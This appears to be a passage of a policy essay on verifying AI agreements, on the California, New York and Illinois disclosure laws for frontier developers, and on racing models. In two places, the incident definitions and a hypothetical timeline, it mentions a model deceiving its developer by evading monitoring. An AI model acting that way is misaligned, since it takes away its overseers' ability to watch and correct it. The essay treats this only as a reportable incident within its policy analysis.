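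According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable, because the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

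This case also suggests that a threat of sabotage can make inspections harder to arrange. A developer that expects an attack has good reason to keep inspectors away from its buildings and networks, since their reports would tell an attacker where to strike. Supporters of deterrence could fairly answer that the locations of most large data centres are already known, so inspectors who checked only the work inside would reveal few new buildings to attack. But cyberattacks depend on details of the networks that inspectors would need to examine.

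Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Spies infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq, so a neutral body for AI would have to convince each side that the other had not infiltrated it.

### A test that would convince both sides

Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for experts to try to defeat the proposed methods. A convincing trial would measure both how well inspectors detect false claims and how many secrets they reveal.

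A trial of a verification method could take place in a working data centre. In randomly chosen months, one team would secretly start a forbidden training run, understate the size of a permitted one or move chips elsewhere. In the other months, it would follow the rules. Inspectors would use only the method on trial, and the organisers would record how long the inspectors took to find each violation and how often they accused the team wrongly. Another team would then receive everything the inspectors had seen and try to work out the design and capabilities of the developer's models.

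Gan's figures suggest that inspectors need at least a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation within the response time, but a cautious government would want much more. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method catches at least 90 percent of violations, inspectors would have to catch 29 in a row. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly accuses an honest developer less than 5 percent of the time, they would need 59 honest trials without a false alarm. Each government should also send its own experts to attack the method, because it would have little reason to trust one that only its rival had tried to beat.

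Verification could begin with export controls. American officials already need to know whether restricted chips are where the buyers say they are, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using that work to test methods that could later support wider agreements. Checking chips' locations would be much easier than checking training runs, however, so a successful trial would provide little evidence that the harder methods work.

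The organisers would have to decide how much to publish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. The organisers could publish detection and false alarm rates and share the successful tricks only with the governments involved. Those governments would then have to trust each other not to use the tricks, at least until engineers had fixed the weaknesses.

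## Disclosure rules for AI developers

Existing disclosure rules require AI developers to give information to the public, governments and auditors, so rivals learn only what becomes public. The most detailed American rules are laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

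All three laws deal with catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety practices and risk test results | Public | By the day of release | Nobody outside, unless the developer hires someone |
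| | | Risks from internal use | State | Every three months | |
| | | Incidents | State | Within 15 days | |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The same as in California | Public and state | Incidents within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | The same, plus audit findings | Public, state and auditor | Incidents within 72 hours, audits yearly | Independent auditor |
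| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Whatever a developer shows an auditor | Auditor | When the developer chooses | Auditor |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Large training runs, risk tests, incidents | European Commission | Partly before release | Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | External auditor | No legal deadline | Auditor |
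| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Internal work | Outside evaluators | During development | Evaluators |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they add safeguards and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

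The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same structure. One difference is that New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, while California's law mentions forwarding only incident reports and reports from employees.

Illinois requires independent audits, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York do not. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, an independent auditor examines each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer then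 has 30 days to publish a redacted report, and the state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor learns more than the state does.

In New York and Illinois, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that only just qualifies as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the maximum first fine would be less than a day's revenue.

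### What developers need not report

Under all three laws, a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly raises the risk. Discovering that a model is dangerous does not count. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is killed or injured. A rival government could therefore steal a developer's best model without triggering an incident report, even if the developer noticed.

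A developer must publish risk assessments once it makes a model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to have the model developed or evaluated. A developer would have to publish a report if it gave a model to 50 business partners for their own use, but not if it used the model only for its own AI research.

### Auditors, Europe and voluntary promises

California's SB 813 sets up a system of voluntary outside audits for AI developers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria and application rules for auditors that want to become "independent verification organizations". If someone later sues over harm an AI system caused, an audit that meets the state's standards counts as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, which gives careful developers some reason to pay for one. The agency must also set up working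 groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which could let rivals learn about each other's safety methods.

AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. A March 2026 draft also barred auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

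The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives a government earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. Developers must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can evaluate the models itself. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, so a model that an American company keeps internal may fall outside it.

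Tam's *United States* (2026), a lawyer's overview of American rules, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and includes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The accord, which no court can enforce, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

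When Amodei called in September for slowing the pace of AI development, he also committed to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same at his company, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models, but the company can still limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October assessment.

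The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Of these arrangements, the channel comes closest to direct disclosure between rivals. But without inspections, each government could check the other's messages only against its own intelligence.

### What has changed since October

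Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal law weaker than the state laws less likely. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In a draft of 19 November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No federal statute yet overrides the state laws.

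According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. This would cover the case that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model leaves out, in which a developer uses a hidden model to speed up its own research. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

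States are still writing their own rules. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to a proposed three-year federal bar on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If such a bar began in 2027 and covered laws already passed, it would block the first two yearly audits in Illinois.

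### Publishing what models can do

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois' law to securities law, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. In a technology race, however, rivals also judge that information, and their reactions can endanger everyone.

The state laws limit this danger because developers publish test summaries when they release a model, and by then rivals can test it themselves. The summaries may add detail about dangerous capabilities, but rivals learn little from them about who is ahead.

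A rule requiring developers to publish the capabilities of unreleased models would have a larger effect, which would depend on the gap between rivals. It could make competition between American companies more dangerous. They are only a few months apart, and in the static models exact information could push rivals that close to cut precautions. The rule could also make competition with China safer, because a Chinese developer seven months back might be too far behind to take that risk, and the American leader could then take more care.

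How decisive the race is also matters, because close rivals take much smaller risks when luck plays a large part in who wins. No law addresses this, and legislators could hardly measure it. American developers can already infer that they are close to one another, so in the earlier example exact figures would add only about two percentage points to the risk. A ban on publishing capabilities is therefore hard to justify, and forcing developers to publish them would do little to make the closest races safer.

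### Telling a government instead of rivals

A government that knows how careful developers are can require a minimum level of safety without revealing anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues' game, with µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, can illustrate the possible effect if no team may choose a safety level below 0.5.

| Information about capabilities | Risk with no minimum | Risk with a minimum of 0.5 |
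|---|---|---|
| Private | 56% | 34% |
| Public | 42% | 21% |

A minimum safety level helps more than any change in what rivals know, because it also makes strong teams more careful. When both capabilities are public, a leader with capability 0.9 facing a rival with 0.7 can keep a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4, since the rival can no longer cut safety enough to overtake it. When capabilities are private, the stronger team raises its safety level from 0.6 to about 0.78, because weaker rivals have less room to get ahead by cutting safety.

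These figures assume that officials can measure and enforce the minimum perfectly. None of the three state laws sets a minimum or lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. Developers write their own frameworks and risk fines for breaking them, but they can change the frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A framework is therefore a weaker commitment than the irreversible one that cut the risk from 60 to 8 percent in an earlier example. Still, if a developer lowers its official standards, rivals should learn about it within a month, which is faster than they usually learn about a new model.

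Confidential reports can also leak. As with spying, a leak makes this game safer on average if only the stronger team learns from it, and slightly more dangerous if only the weaker team does.

Official publications can give rivals hints even without a leak. California will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027. If there are only five large developers and the report describes one incident, each developer that wasn't involved knows that it happened at one of the other four, and news coverage or staff gossip could narrow that further. Redactions also give hints, since the laws require developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why. If a developer removes its biology results on national security grounds, rivals can guess that the results were serious, much as Soviet readers learned from a deletion in the Smyth Report. Congressional hearings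 could expose more, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the topics that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate.

### Reporting unreleased models

The strongest reason for reporting internal progress comes from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which secret cheating is less profitable when rivals find out sooner. The quarterly summaries are the only regular reports on internal models that the state laws require. They go to officials, but rivals can respond to a violation only after they learn of it.

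Even if a state told rivals as soon as a filing showed that a developer had broken an agreed pace, a developer that filed quarterly could start cheating the day after a filing and go undetected for three months. In the harsher of the earlier examples, the agreed pace holds only if cheating is detected within about two months, so quarterly reports would be too slow but monthly ones would be fast enough. In the milder example, the limit is about six years, so even ordinary product releases would reveal cheating in time. The right reporting interval therefore depends on profit rates that nobody has measured for AI developers.

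Frequent reports would also be useless if they covered the wrong facts. A company could summarize the risks from internal use without disclosing how capable the model is or how fast the company is advancing. To support pacing, evaluators would have to report whether a company's strongest internal model is further ahead of its public ones than an agreement allows. They could publish a yes or no answer and keep the measurements confidential.

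### One dangerous model under two laws

In a hypothetical case, tests at a large developer show in February 2028 that its new model can give expert help in making a biological weapon. The company uses the model internally while it builds safeguards, then releases it on 1 June. It files its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, and its yearly audit ends in September.

| Date | Event | Who learns under California's law | Who learns under Illinois' law |
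|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Tests reveal the capability | The company | The company |
| 31 March | Quarterly filing | State emergency office | State emergency agency |
| 1 June | Release, with a risk summary | Public and rivals | Public and rivals |
| 30 September | End of the audit | No audit | Auditor, who sees unredacted records |
| 30 October | Deadline for publishing the audit | No audit | Public and rivals learn whether the company followed its framework |

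Officials learn of the danger after 50 days at the earliest, and rivals after 112 days. Even the 50-day figure is optimistic, because the filing covers only risks from internal use, and the company might decide that a model's ability to help with weapons is dangerous only once outsiders can use it. Officials would then learn nothing before release. If the company never released the model, California's law would not require it to publish anything about the tests. An Illinois auditor could still examine whether the company had followed its own rules for internal use, though redactions might keep the capability secret.

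If staff discovered on 20 February that the model had also deceived the company by evading monitoring in a way that greatly increased the risk, the company would have to tell Illinois within 72 hours and California by 6 March. Officials in both states would learn of the deception weeks before the quarterly filing, but they would not have to tell rivals. A rival that noticed a long gap between releases could not tell whether the company was adding safeguards or had fallen behind.

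In this example, a company that delays a release for safety gets no credit from its rivals. If it wanted rivals to slow down too, it would have to announce the delay and let an evaluator confirm it, which neither law requires.

### What the modellers recommend

The state laws do not follow Armstrong and colleagues' advice to share capabilities only when µ and enmity are both low. But they do little harm by the modellers' standards, because they require publication so late.

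Emery-Xu and colleagues advise governments to find out how uncertain competitors are about technical progress before encouraging them to reveal capabilities. They tentatively favour disclosure at an early, uncertain stage. A law written then could become harmful as the route to the technology becomes clearer, so legislators who followed this advice would need to review it regularly. Their case for openness over private knowledge also rests partly on the faulty rule for private information, so it is a weak basis for a law.

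Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency about internal capabilities depends on firms responding to one another, so it supports disclosure to competitors who can slow down together. It does not show that telling only a regulator would have the same effect.

These recommendations suggest different rules for different kinds of information. Bostrom argues for sharing safety techniques, and Askell and colleagues expect visible precautions to build trust. Both points support publishing safety frameworks. The best argument for revealing internal progress is that rivals need to know whether restraint is mutual, so a rule could limit that disclosure to whether a developer is holding back. Detailed capability scores help officials and auditors judge safeguards, but rivals rarely need them.

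### Objections

The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets. An auditor in Illinois can see the unredacted originals, but the developer can stop the auditor from copying them. This protects secrets better than full publication would, but the public has to rely on the auditor. If redactions removed all the important evidence, outsiders could learn that an auditor had checked the company but couldn't judge the auditor's conclusion.

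Security is a more serious concern. A state office that holds risk summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target for spies. Rivals may also be more provoked by learning how close a project is to success than by learning that it exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state finishes a weapon predicts a preventive attack better than the fact that it is arming. Governments could reduce this danger by asking developers for evidence about safeguards but not for forecasts of when a capability will arrive. They would still need to protect the files well, since even a summary could reveal which company has the most dangerous model.

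Disclosure could also feed hype. A company required to publish alarming test results might use them to advertise its strength, and rivals might respond by rushing. The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones, but they allow statements that a developer makes in good faith and with good reason. The ban mostly doesn't cover other boasts, such as claims about an unreleased model's mathematical ability. Audits would help more than the ban alone, since a company is less likely to exaggerate to someone who can check its records.

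Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of government efforts to slow development think regulation mainly protects established companies. The revenue threshold partly addresses this objection by exempting smaller developers from the frameworks, quarterly summaries and audits. But it also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model, and a recklessly ambitious newcomer is the kind of laggard that worries the modellers.

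The models may also be too simple to guide law. Their results change with µ, enmity and decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI, so a rule that depended on their exact values would be a mistake. The case for publishing and checking precautions depends less on those values than the case for publishing capabilities does, although visible precautions can still tempt a rival to overtake. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

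The laws could also produce some of the missing evidence. California must review its definitions every year from 2027, and New York's office must recommend changes to its law from 2028. If the states also collected the dates on which developers finished, first used and released each model, they could measure how long rivals remain unaware of it. They could then base the reporting interval on this data instead of choosing three months for convenience.
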